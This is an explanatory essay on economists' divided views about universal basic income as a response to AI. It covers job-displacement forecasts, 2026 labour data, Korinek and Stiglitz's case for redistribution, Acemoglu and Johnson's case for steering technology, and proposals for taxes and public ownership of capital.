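# How economists divide on universal basic income as a response to AI

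## What is a universal basic income, and why has AI divided economists over it?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, or every adult, with no test of income and no duty to work. The Basic Income Earth Network, a charity devoted to the idea, prints a five-part definition beside Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026). Under this definition, the payment is made at regular intervals and in cash, so people can spend it as they like. It goes to individuals, not households. It is universal, so high earners receive it too, and unconditional, so nobody has to look for work to keep it.

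Several other policies overlap with a UBI. A negative income tax also guarantees a minimum income, but the payment shrinks as a person's earnings rise. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000 and someone who earns $24,000 gets nothing. Universal basic capital gives every citizen income-earning assets, such as company shares, instead of a cash payment. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job, for a limited time and usually only while they look for another.

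Universal basic income is older than the worry about AI. Andrew Yang had already popularized it in the United States during the 2020 Democratic presidential primary, according to Semafor. AI raises a new problem. Most households live on what they earn, and Mureithi asks how they will share in the wealth if a few companies can produce more with fewer workers. Economists disagree first about whether that future is likely.

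### How output can rise while pay falls

Economists who study automation think of a job as a bundle of tasks. Technology takes over some tasks, as it did with telephone operators and much of farm work, and creates or enlarges others. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar gives content moderators and rideshare drivers as examples of work that technology has created or enlarged.

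Since the industrial revolution, the second effect has been stronger. Production still required tasks that machines could not do, which Chandar calls "weak links", so employers kept competing to hire people to do them.

That outcome is not guaranteed, as a simple example shows. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, while the rest goes to owners of capital, land and other assets. In an economy with an output of 100, where people do 60 of every 100 tasks and each task earns an equal share of income, workers get 60. If AI takes over ten of their tasks and raises output to 110, workers get half of 110, or 55. The average worker is then 8% poorer even though the economy is 10% richer. Output would have to rise by 20% to keep pay where it was. But if the same technology also creates enough new tasks for people to bring the labour share back up to 56%, workers get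 61.6, nearly 3% more than they started with.

One implication is that mediocre automation can hurt workers more than brilliant automation does. A machine only slightly cheaper than a person still replaces the person but adds little to output, so there is little extra income to make up for the lost work. Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, makes the same distinction between automation and new tasks in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He says AI truly complements people when it lets them do things they could not do before, not when it just speeds up their existing work.

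The labour share was already falling in many countries before generative AI arrived. Economists still argue over how much of the fall to blame on technology and how much on globalisation, market power, weaker unions or ageing populations.

### What economists forecast

In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal published forecasts by 16 economists, including Chandar. According to Chandar, all of them expected AI to raise productivity, while five predicted a net loss of jobs, eight predicted no change and two predicted net growth. Those counts add up to only 15. The newsletter Platformer, excerpted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported that three predicted growth. The five who expected losses were Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo, Justin Wolfers and Chandar. They also said AI was more likely to replace workers than complement them.

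But they do not all have the same future in mind. Chandar was thinking about fifty years ahead, and expects fewer people to work mainly because more will be able to afford not to. Chandar points out that many people would quit if the government gave everyone a million dollars a year, but most would turn up if they had to work 40 hours a week to get it. So a forecast of "fewer jobs" may mean that people are destitute or that they can afford to retire early, depending on who receives the income that AI generates.

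Acemoglu forecasts far smaller gains from the technology itself. In the interview with Lichtenberg, Acemoglu puts the likely gain in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) at about 0.55% over the next decade. Acemoglu expects firms to find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, which would add 1% to 1.5% to GDP. As a rough rule, the productivity gain equals the share of the economy that AI affects times the average cost saving there, so a 0.55% gain from 5% of tasks implies a saving of about 11%. With half of all tasks and a saving of 40%, the same rule gives a 20% gain, so the forecasts differ because their inputs differ. Acemoglu accepts that something close to artificial general intelligence would bring huge gains, but in June 2026 doubted that it was near, and that judgement is the part of the estimate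 that new developments could most easily change.

Later that month the Journal ran a debate among Anton Korinek, David Autor and Martha Gimbel, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026). Their other statements from the same year show how much their starting positions differ. Korinek, of the University of Virginia, takes seriously the possibility that AI will become better than people at every task. Korinek told The New York Times that the existing safety net helps people through temporary shocks, but that this "might actually be a more permanent shock". The Oman Observer also ran the article, as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). Korinek was then about to take leave to join the AI company Anthropic.

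Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, thinks people dwell too much on what AI can do and too little on whether anyone adopts it. Many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have gone digital. Gimbel asks how painful the transition will be.

Autor, of MIT, looks at which part of a job the machine takes over. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, begin with accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Forty years ago the two occupations looked alike, and computers seemed likely to eliminate both, but their fortunes then diverged. If software takes over the easy part of a job, the rest demands more expertise and can pay better, though fewer people qualify for it. If software takes over the hard part, more people can do what remains, and the pay falls. Counting jobs would miss much of this change in pay and required expertise.

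In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil reduces such disagreements to two questions: how fast AI will improve and spread, and how strongly and quickly it will create new work. That seems right about jobs, but larger polls show that many economists have no firm view on either question. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of US economists in which almost two-thirds were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. A quarter disagreed that it would, and fewer than a tenth agreed. More than half, however, expected AI to reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers.

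Another survey, by Ezra Karger and colleagues in March 2026, asked economists for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports the results for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The US rate was 62.6% in 2025. The economists forecast a rate of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid, a difference of about four percentage points. The range around the rapid forecast is wide, from 45.5% to 61.0%. Most of the economists thought rapid progress was plausible but unlikely.

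### What the employment figures showed by late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Hourly wages had risen 3% over the year and prices 3.7%, so the average hour's pay bought less than it had a year earlier. The job losses are hard to attribute to AI, because the largest that Rainey lists, 31,000, came in leisure and hospitality, while manufacturing grew with the help of investment in AI.

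There had been no wave of layoffs either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect layoffs to stay low for about another year, but they estimate that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, mostly during recessions.

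The weakness is in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a much smaller estimate of AI's effect from Goldman, about 11,000 net jobs lost a month, down from 16,000 two months earlier. The 11,000 is equal to about 0.2 per cent of the 5.4 million hires employers made in September.

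The best evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring, and from occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use AI to assist workers, which fits the task account well. However, the gap narrows when the researchers control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and they do not present the figures as proof of cause.

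Other researchers have looked for the same damage in unemployment and not found it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. These results are compatible with the 19% gap, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the payroll count of programmers but is not unemployed.

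Unemployment insurance generally covers only people who have lost a job. The Oman Observer article notes that many new graduates, whom AI may hit first, do not qualify. That is at least as much a reason to fix unemployment insurance as to replace it with a payment to everyone.

### Who revived the proposal

Technology executives did much to bring basic income back into the news in 2025 and 2026. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called for a "universal high income" through regular federal cheques. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backs a similar concept, according to Semafor, although Mureithi describes his proposal as people owning a share of the productivity that AI generates, which sounds closer to universal basic capital. Neither is an economist, and both have a commercial interest in AI. Musk has also predicted that AI will make work "optional", a much bolder forecast than most economists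 will make.

Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz want governments to redistribute the gains from AI if it reduces what people can earn by working. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, also of MIT, favour steering, which means using taxes, research funding, rules or bargaining power to change which technologies companies develop. A third group of economists objects to a basic income because of its cost or its effects on work incentives or inflation, whatever AI's effects.

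## Why do Korinek and Stiglitz argue for redistribution?

Korinek and Stiglitz made their argument before the current boom in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017, published as a book chapter in 2019), they took the view that AI was more likely to replace workers than to assist them. They also criticized their fellow economists for pointing out that new technology can make everybody better off without explaining how that would happen, and they tried to explain it in the paper.

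### When everyone can gain

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. New technology increases what an economy can produce, so in a well-functioning market the winners gain more than the losers lose. If the winners compensate the losers, everyone can end up better off.

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers earn 60 and the owners of capital and land get 40. AI raises output to 150, but wages fall to 45 and owners' income rises to 105. Owners have gained 65, which is the 50 of new output plus 15 that used to go to workers. A transfer of 15 puts workers back at 60 and leaves owners with 90, more than twice what they had. A transfer of 45 would keep the workers' share of income at 60%. Any transfer between 15 and 65 leaves neither group worse off than before AI, and choosing among them requires a judgment about fairness.

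Korinek and Stiglitz call Luddism, or resistance to new technology, a rational response for workers who lose from automation and get too little in transfers to make up for it. They add that where workers are a majority of voters, sensible innovators would support redistribution out of self-interest.

Transfers usually involve some loss, though, because taxes can discourage work and investment, and administration costs money. In the example, owners gain 65 and workers need only 15, so owners would still be ahead even if more than three-quarters of the money were lost. But if AI raised output only to 105 while wages still fell to 45, owners would gain just 20. If more than a quarter of what they paid were then lost, they couldn't fully compensate workers without ending up worse off than before. So the case for compensation is easiest to make if AI turns out to be very productive, and hardest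 under the small gains that Acemoglu forecasts.

Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a worse case, in which even costless transfers would not leave everyone better off. In the early twentieth century, farming became much more productive and food prices collapsed. Farmers whose land had lost its value could not borrow to move to the cities, and they stopped buying manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too. On this reading of the Great Depression, better technology made both groups poorer for years. Korinek and Stiglitz don't claim that AI will do the same, but the example explains why they care about retraining and mobility as well as money.

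Korinek and Stiglitz also respond to people who see redistribution as interference with the market. They argue that it makes up for missing insurance. If people could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or founders of AI companies, they would have insured themselves against AI cutting their wages, and those who became founders would now be paying those who became workers. Nobody sold such policies, partly because nobody can write a contract about a technology before its invention.

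Korinek and Stiglitz accept that full insurance would leave founders with little reason to innovate, so I find no fixed size of transfer in their argument.

Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that moderate taxes would do much harm. They see little reason to think Bill Gates would have invested less if he had known in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

### Two ways AI raises inequality

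Part of the inequality comes from what innovators earn. A patent, a trade secret or a head start lets a company charge more than it needs to recover its costs. Governments can tax this surplus, or reduce it with competition policy or shorter patents. Shorter patents bring prices down sooner but risk slowing innovation. Lower prices also mostly help people with money to spend, so Korinek and Stiglitz think low-paid workers may gain more from programmes funded by a tax on the surplus.

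AI also changes what other people's work and property are worth, including people who had nothing to do with inventing it. Korinek and Stiglitz show this with a simple production function:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Output (Y) depends on capital (K) and on labour, which is the sum of human labour (H) and machine labour (M). Adding the two means that a machine can do anything a worker can. In a competitive market, one extra machine earns the going wage, and output rises by that amount. Labour is now more plentiful relative to capital, so the wage falls and capital earns more. Since the new machine's earnings account for all of the extra output, whatever existing labour loses goes to the owners of capital, who have done nothing to earn it.

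A distortionary tax changes behaviour, for example by making work or investment less worthwhile. A tax on a windfall need not do this. Suppose AI raises the rent on a plot of land from 10 to 20, and the government takes 8 of the extra 10. The owner still gains 2, and the tax can't reduce the amount of land.

Landowners may also receive much of the gain. If companies can build machines and factories without limit, wages need not fall, although labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, its price rises as machines multiply. Real wages then fall, and the owners of the scarce resource collect the gains. In theory, a fixed resource is the easiest thing to tax without damaging the economy.

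Unlike land, most of what AI companies own has to be built, and companies will build fewer data centres if they expect a heavy tax on the returns. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that their result requires a government to distinguish windfalls on old capital from the returns that attract new capital. Profits can also move abroad, and rich innovators can use their money to lobby against redistribution. In a newer model, from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), taxes on workers whose pay AI raises compensate workers whose pay AI cuts, and everyone gains, but the model avoids any harm from the taxes by assuming that the supply of labour is fixed.

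Redistribution is also harder across borders. In GovAI's *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*, a conversation from about 2021, Stiglitz says that a country can tax its own billionaires and pay its own citizens who lose out. No comparable system exists to compensate a poor country whose unskilled labour loses value because of technology that somebody else owns.

### Why they favour steering too

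Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that if a government cannot move money between people but can influence which technologies companies develop, it should give up some output if doing so raises the pay of poorer people.

The invented economy could use either of two technologies. The first produces 150 and pays workers 45, as before, which leaves owners 105. The second produces 130 and pays workers 70 and owners 60. If transfers are free, the first is better for everyone, because moving 30 from owners to workers gives each group 75. If political limits keep the transfer to 10, workers get 55 under the first technology, which is less than they had before AI, and the second is much better for them.

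Korinek and Stiglitz thought that the large transfers needed to support a displaced workforce might be politically hard to sustain, and that jobs also give people identity, pride and meaning. They also argued against leaving the choice of technology to companies, because where workers have bargaining power, a company may adopt technology that makes them easier to replace even if it is less efficient. Their remedies include lower taxes on labour and public research money for tools that assist workers.

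In the 2026 version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology is more valuable where safety nets work badly. As technology devalues labour, the benefit of steering rises at first, but past a certain point it falls and redistribution becomes the better policy. Suppose the technology that replaces workers eventually produces 1,000, while the one that employs them still produces 130 and pays them 70. Steering would then give up 870 of output to protect wages that a transfer of 70 could replace.

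Korinek and Stiglitz support much of what Acemoglu and Johnson recommend, but they expect it to stop working if AI becomes capable enough. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek argues that steering AI now would allow time to build the institutions that people may need later.

### What they say about a basic income

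Stiglitz supports redistribution, but in the GovAI conversation he says he is "quite against the UBI" for the next 30 or 40 years. He thinks the world needs a huge amount of work on clean energy, infrastructure and education, and that governments should make sure everyone who wants a job can get a decently paid one. He would consider a UBI if robots one day produced everything people need. When Korinek asked whether faster progress in AI would change this timetable, Stiglitz said he could not see labour becoming surplus so soon.

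That answer is less convincing if robots improve as quickly as software has. A need for solar panels creates jobs only if hiring people is the cheapest way to install them. Stiglitz's objection to a UBI therefore depends partly on a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

Korinek and Stiglitz are also unenthusiastic about a UBI in their 2017 paper. They write that if people get meaning from work, subsidising jobs is better than giving everyone a lump sum. But they are unsure that people need jobs for meaning, since most find a meaningful life in retirement. They consider something closer to a UBI only in their most speculative scenario, where superintelligent machines bid up the price of land and energy. People might then need either protected rights to those resources or an income that keeps pace with their price.

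Korinek's later work with Megan Juelfs, *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, is more favourable to paying people whether or not they work. According to Korinek and Lockwood's summary in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a work requirement makes sense only if work has benefits that people ignore when deciding whether to do it. Some of these benefits may go to others, such as greater political stability, and some to the workers themselves, if they underestimate how much they need the structure of a working day. This is a useful correction to the 2017 argument, because someone who knows that they enjoy their job already has a reason to keep it, so enjoyment alone does not justify a subsidy.

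Korinek does not insist on a UBI either. In the INET article he suggests public stakes in AI companies or a "Seed Universal Income" that would grow automatically with non-labour income. The seed income could start small and become large only if income shifted away from workers, which should make it easier to accept for economists who doubt that this will happen.

*Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), the slides for a June keynote at the Bank of England, lists both universal basic capital and UBI as forms of income not tied to work. The title refers to AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The slides leave open whether work should be mandatory. They list the Anthropic Institute among Korinek's affiliations and include a disclaimer that the views are his own. His leave at Anthropic ties him to a company that such policies would affect, though he had been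 making the case for redistribution since 2017.

### What to tax when wages shrink

Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, which is awkward if wages are what AI erodes. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a labour tax could raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how much people cut back their work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the government can raise at most 46% of output by taxing labour when the labour share is 60%, and at most 18% when it is 20%. Total US taxes are about 25% of GDP, so in the second case even the most lucrative labour tax could not fund a government as large relative to GDP as today's, let alone a new benefit. But total output might be far larger by then, so 18% of it could still buy more than 25% does now.

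Korinek and Lockwood would turn next to taxing consumption. Someone with $100 who can earn 10% a year can spend $100 now or $110 in a year. If a tax takes half of whatever they spend, they can buy $50 worth of goods now or $55 worth in a year, so waiting still pays 10%. If the tax takes half of investment income instead, waiting pays only 5%, and people have less reason to save. A consumption tax therefore taxes wealth when its owners spend it, without discouraging them from saving. However, an unexpected increase hurts people already living off their savings, and very high rates would encourage evasion.

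The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax the AI services that households buy than the chips or robots that businesses use, because the latter discourages investment. They would also tax excess profits and scarce resources heavily where governments can identify them. In their model, the government distributes the revenue equally to everyone, which is effectively a UBI, but they assume this to keep the mathematics simple.

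In a second and much more speculative stage, AI systems own most capital and use its output for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to deciding how much fruit to take from a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best tax on AI capital is about 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future. Under another set of standard assumptions, it is about 11%. Both figures apply only if the state can still make the owners of AI pay.

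### Income or ownership

Governments could also share out the assets instead of taxing the income from them. Autor favours doing this through universal basic capital. A related idea is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. Alaska's pays residents a dividend, while Norway's helps to pay for public services.

The economic argument for a government to buy shares is that they act as insurance. Korinek and Lockwood point out that if AI disappoints, the shares earn little but wages hold up. If AI transforms the economy, the shares should pay more just as wages and the taxes on them shrink. A government can therefore start buying before it knows which will happen.

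Providing people with an income from shares would take a lot of shares. At a payout of 4% a year, $50,000 in shares yields $2,000, and an income of $12,000 takes $300,000 in shares per person. Someone has to pay for them, and if their price already reflects high hopes for AI, the buyer may get only an ordinary return. Buying early helps only to the extent that investors underestimate AI's future profits.

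*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) also makes a political argument, ranking the proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could take over most people's jobs. A UBI gives citizens no control over companies beyond their votes for the governments that regulate and tax them. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state act as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives people their own votes and dividends, which they keep even if the company moves abroad. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can now strike.

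Control may matter because a UBI depends on the goodwill of governments and the companies they tax. Democracy and the welfare state developed when employers needed large numbers of healthy, educated workers, who could strike if they were ignored. If machines do the work, people lose that leverage, and support for the payments might disappear too.

Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Almost every rich country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including disabled people and especially the elderly. This is good evidence that such support can last, but not that it would last if hardly anyone had bargaining power. Pensioners paid taxes when they worked, and today's workers expect to become pensioners.

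Owning shares does not fully solve the problem, because shares have value only while courts enforce property rights, and a government that could cancel a UBI could also tax away the dividends. Still, a government might find it harder to seize people's property than to let a benefit lose value over time.

Trammell and Ho see three reasons why a government might provide capital directly instead of a UBI that people could use to buy shares. People may save too little, a large fund may invest more cheaply, and widely spread ownership may protect everyone from domination by a few owners. This protection is the hardest of the three goals to achieve with cash, because each person pays the full cost of a share while most of the protection it brings goes to other people.

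## Why would Acemoglu and Johnson rather steer the technology?

In *Power and progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) want to influence which machines companies build, so that people keep earning good wages from their own work. They argue that people choose the direction of technology, that companies currently have too much incentive to automate, and that other choices would create new tasks for workers. Redistribution begins after companies have made these choices, so on this view, adopting a UBI means accepting an outcome that governments could prevent.

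### Why higher productivity may not raise wages

Acemoglu and Johnson think higher productivity doesn't always raise wages. Many people expect it to, because a more productive company wants to sell more, so it hires more people, and competition for workers raises pay. Acemoglu and Johnson call this idea the "productivity bandwagon", and they think it can fail at either the hiring stage or the pay stage.

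A company decides whether to hire based on what one more worker would add, which can differ greatly from what the average worker produces. Acemoglu and Johnson illustrate this with an old joke about a factory with one man and one dog. The man is there to feed the dog, and the dog is there to keep the man away from the equipment. Output per worker is enormous, but the factory has no reason to hire a second man. Self-checkout tills are a milder case. Shops employ fewer cashiers, but customers do the scanning, so groceries get hardly any cheaper and few new jobs appear elsewhere. The early car industry went better for workers. Ford automated heavily, but mass production also needed designers, machine operators and clerks, and the industry grew from a few thousand workers in 1899 to more than 400,000 in the 1920s.

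Even a worker who produces more may not earn more. Medieval peasants could not leave for a better employer. In MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023), Johnson calls Europe's cathedrals symbols of expropriation "made possible by higher productivity". In modern companies, pay depends partly on bargaining. American baseball players earned little in the 1950s and 1960s, despite large television revenues, until they found ways to demand a share of the money. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore want stronger unions as well as different machines.

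The historical evidence is more mixed than this suggests. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics blogger Noah Smith points out that China built its garment industry with descendants of the textile machines that Acemoglu and Johnson blame for stagnant wages in early industrial Britain, yet Chinese wages soared. This seems to make it harder to label machines as good or bad for workers. Smith also cites an estimate that British real wages rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker rose by about 16%. If that is right, workers gained little mainly because there was little growth to share.

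### Why companies might automate too much

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives several reasons why companies may not buy tools that help workers unless they are encouraged to, even if those tools are productive.

One reason to steer the technology, which Korinek and Stiglitz also raise, is that a company may choose a less productive machine to keep more of the profit. Suppose a company's skilled workers produce $100 worth of goods and are hard to replace, so they can demand $60 in wages and leave the company $40. A new machine lowers output to $95 but makes the workers easy to replace, so they accept $45. The company now keeps $50, which is $10 more than before, even though total output has fallen by $5.

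Taxes also encourage companies to replace workers with machines. Acemoglu and Johnson put the average US tax on labour at about 25%, and the tax on equipment and software at less than 5%. Suppose a worker costs $100,000 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $110,000. With tax, the worker costs $125,000 and the machine no more than $115,500, so the company buys the machine even though the machine uses more resources. If both were taxed at the same rate, the company would hire the worker.

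Acemoglu and Johnson would sharply reduce or abolish payroll taxes and modestly raise taxes on capital. Korinek and Lockwood's concern about discouraging investment applies to the increase in capital taxes. Reducing or abolishing payroll taxes would create a budget shortfall.

Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the ambitions of the AI industry. Large AI companies know how to sell automation, start-ups build what those companies might buy, and many researchers see AGI as the highest goal of their field. But nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, and Acemoglu and colleagues say they rely on anecdotes. In one version of the paper's abstract, they write that these problems lead to underinvestment in pro-worker AI, but in the National Bureau of Economic Research version they write only that the problems "may" do so, which fits the evidence better.

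### What they would build instead

Pro-worker AI makes workers' skills more valuable or creates new tasks for people, instead of replacing them. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two tools for repairing aircraft, both of which help the airline. The first gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can follow them, so trained mechanics lose their advantage. The second makes a mechanic's training more valuable by suggesting tests, handling the paperwork and providing realistic faults to practise on.

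Some of their examples already exist. Schneider Electric has a tool that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults and reportedly halves the time engineers need to write maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for these workers, but they have no wage data, and a company could also respond by employing fewer engineers.

A Chinese delivery platform provides better evidence. Couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building, and couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that turned their typed messages into speech and customers' replies into text. These couriers tended to work longer hours and stay longer on the platform, and once the gap in reviews closed, they outperformed the others.

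Other tools are harder to classify. A start-up has built an assistant that tells cleaners which product will remove a stain and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only the first potentially pro-worker, but they guess that the technology is much the same and that the difference is in the intention behind it. They cannot say whether employers will come to use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses its app. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that he still doesn't know what the term means after reading the paper. The ambiguity also makes policy harder, because a government can subsidise software but has much less control over how employers use it.

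Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a machine working alone must be nearly flawless, while one advising an expert can make mistakes and still help. That argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. In February 2026 they thought AGI was distant and called it foolish to plan as if AGI were certain. In April, Acemoglu said on Jon Stewart's podcast The Weekly Show (2026) that he could not rule out it all happening within five years. If it does happen, machines will also do the new tasks.

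### Who would do the steering?

Smith doubts that anyone can tell in advance which inventions will help workers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but hiring and pay for radiologists boomed. If inventors get this wrong, Smith sees no reason to expect a panel of economists or officials to do better.

Economists disagree even about how existing machines affect workers. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages. Smith lists studies from Canada, Spain and Japan in which companies that adopted robots employed more people. Those studies don't settle the question, because the companies may have taken customers from rivals that then laid people off. Smith accepts that the effect on the whole economy is unknown.

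Acemoglu and Johnson want more variety in research, not an end to automation. They would subsidise technologies that raise the labour share. They do not think governments need a perfect test to identify these technologies, but nobody can measure the labour share of an invention before it exists.

Acemoglu and Johnson's main precedents for steering technology are renewable energy and HIV drugs, where campaigners won public funding that drew in researchers. In both cases, researchers could measure success, by tracking carbon emissions or testing whether a drug controlled the virus. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that the effect of digital technology on wages is much harder to determine, which is also why they oppose a tax on automation for now.

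Some of their policies need much less foresight. A government can tax workers and machines equally without predicting anything. Smith's own alternative, a wage subsidy funded by taxes on capital income, does not depend on prediction either, because it rewards any company that finds a way to pay people more, whatever technology it uses.

Governments could also steer AI through public spending. US government insurance programmes pay 43% of the country's health costs, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that governments set goals for AI in both sectors, and that Medicare and Medicaid pay for care from nurse practitioners who use AI tools. States would also have to loosen licensing rules, or doctors could stop nurses from taking on the new work. Federal incentives and penalties have already helped raise the share of hospitals with electronic health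 records from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade, but it is less clear whether the same method can raise wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues also propose research grants, competitive prizes, AI experts in government, tougher antitrust enforcement and a greater say for workers. They want people to have stronger rights over the work that trains AI. Acemoglu said on The Weekly Show that a good tool for novice electricians needs records of experienced electricians solving the hardest problems. Few electricians will provide those records if a company can use them for free to build their replacement.

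Steering gained prominent support in July 2026, when Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham organised a statement called "We Must Act Now". More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released it, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reported later that week that the total was approaching 2,000. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did and call for institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans", but they do not name any policies.

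Acemoglu signed only after helping to revise the text. Smith quotes a post on Noahpinion in which Acemoglu says that he could not have signed the first version and that he wholeheartedly agrees with the ending about steering. Smith suspects that Acemoglu added that part, though Acemoglu doesn't say which words he changed. Smith refused to sign, partly because he did not want to endorse whatever policies the organisers might propose later.

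John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was blunter, writing "You must be kidding," according to Axios. He was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and thinks the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. This is a good argument against choosing winners before anyone understands the technology, but a weaker one against taxing workers and machines equally, because the United States already influences the choice between them by taxing workers more heavily.

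### Why they call a basic income "defeatist"

In their book, Acemoglu and Johnson support a stronger safety net and more redistribution, but they reject a UBI. They object that it gives money to people who don't need it, which is mostly a concern about cost. They object even more to the claim that often comes with it, that AI will inevitably leave most people without work and the only remaining question is how to support them. They call this "defeatist" and say it flatters technology executives who see themselves as talented people generously financing everyone else.

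Acemoglu has developed these objections without Johnson. In *Why Universal Basic Income might not be the answer* (2019), he conceded that a UBI would be better than mass impoverishment, if those were the only choices. He thought it might even create a new constituency to challenge the influence of big money in politics. But he compared it to the "bread and circuses" that Roman rulers used to pacify the masses. He argued that modern welfare states came from ordinary people making demands, while a UBI would come from above and give them no political power.

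These claims are hard to reconcile, because a new constituency that challenges big money has some political power. Voters could also demand a UBI themselves, just as they demanded pensions, and Andrew Yang campaigned for one.

In *Is Universal Basic Income a good idea?* (2021), Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, defended a version of UBI in a debate with Acemoglu. He proposes a "universal basic dividend", in which companies would hand over perhaps 10% of their shares to a public fund, residents would receive the dividends, and the central bank would top up the payments with new money. He rejects a UBI that replaces the welfare state or relies on ordinary taxes.

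The dividends alone would probably provide little income. If a country's companies were worth $200,000 per resident and paid 2% a year in dividends, a tenth of the shares would bring each person $400 a year. Most of a liveable income would have to come from the central bank, and Acemoglu had already argued in 2019 that newly printed money could not pay for a permanent UBI.

Varoufakis has a better argument about bargaining. Rich parents set up trust funds so that their children can turn down bad jobs, and he wants everyone to have that freedom. Acemoglu replied that there was no evidence that a UBI would raise wages, and that minimum wages and worker protections were proven alternatives. But Acemoglu and Johnson's own account of wages partly supports Varoufakis, because people who can afford to walk away from a job can usually bargain for more. They also fear, however, that a higher minimum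 wage will encourage companies to automate, and a UBI that made workers more expensive could do the same.

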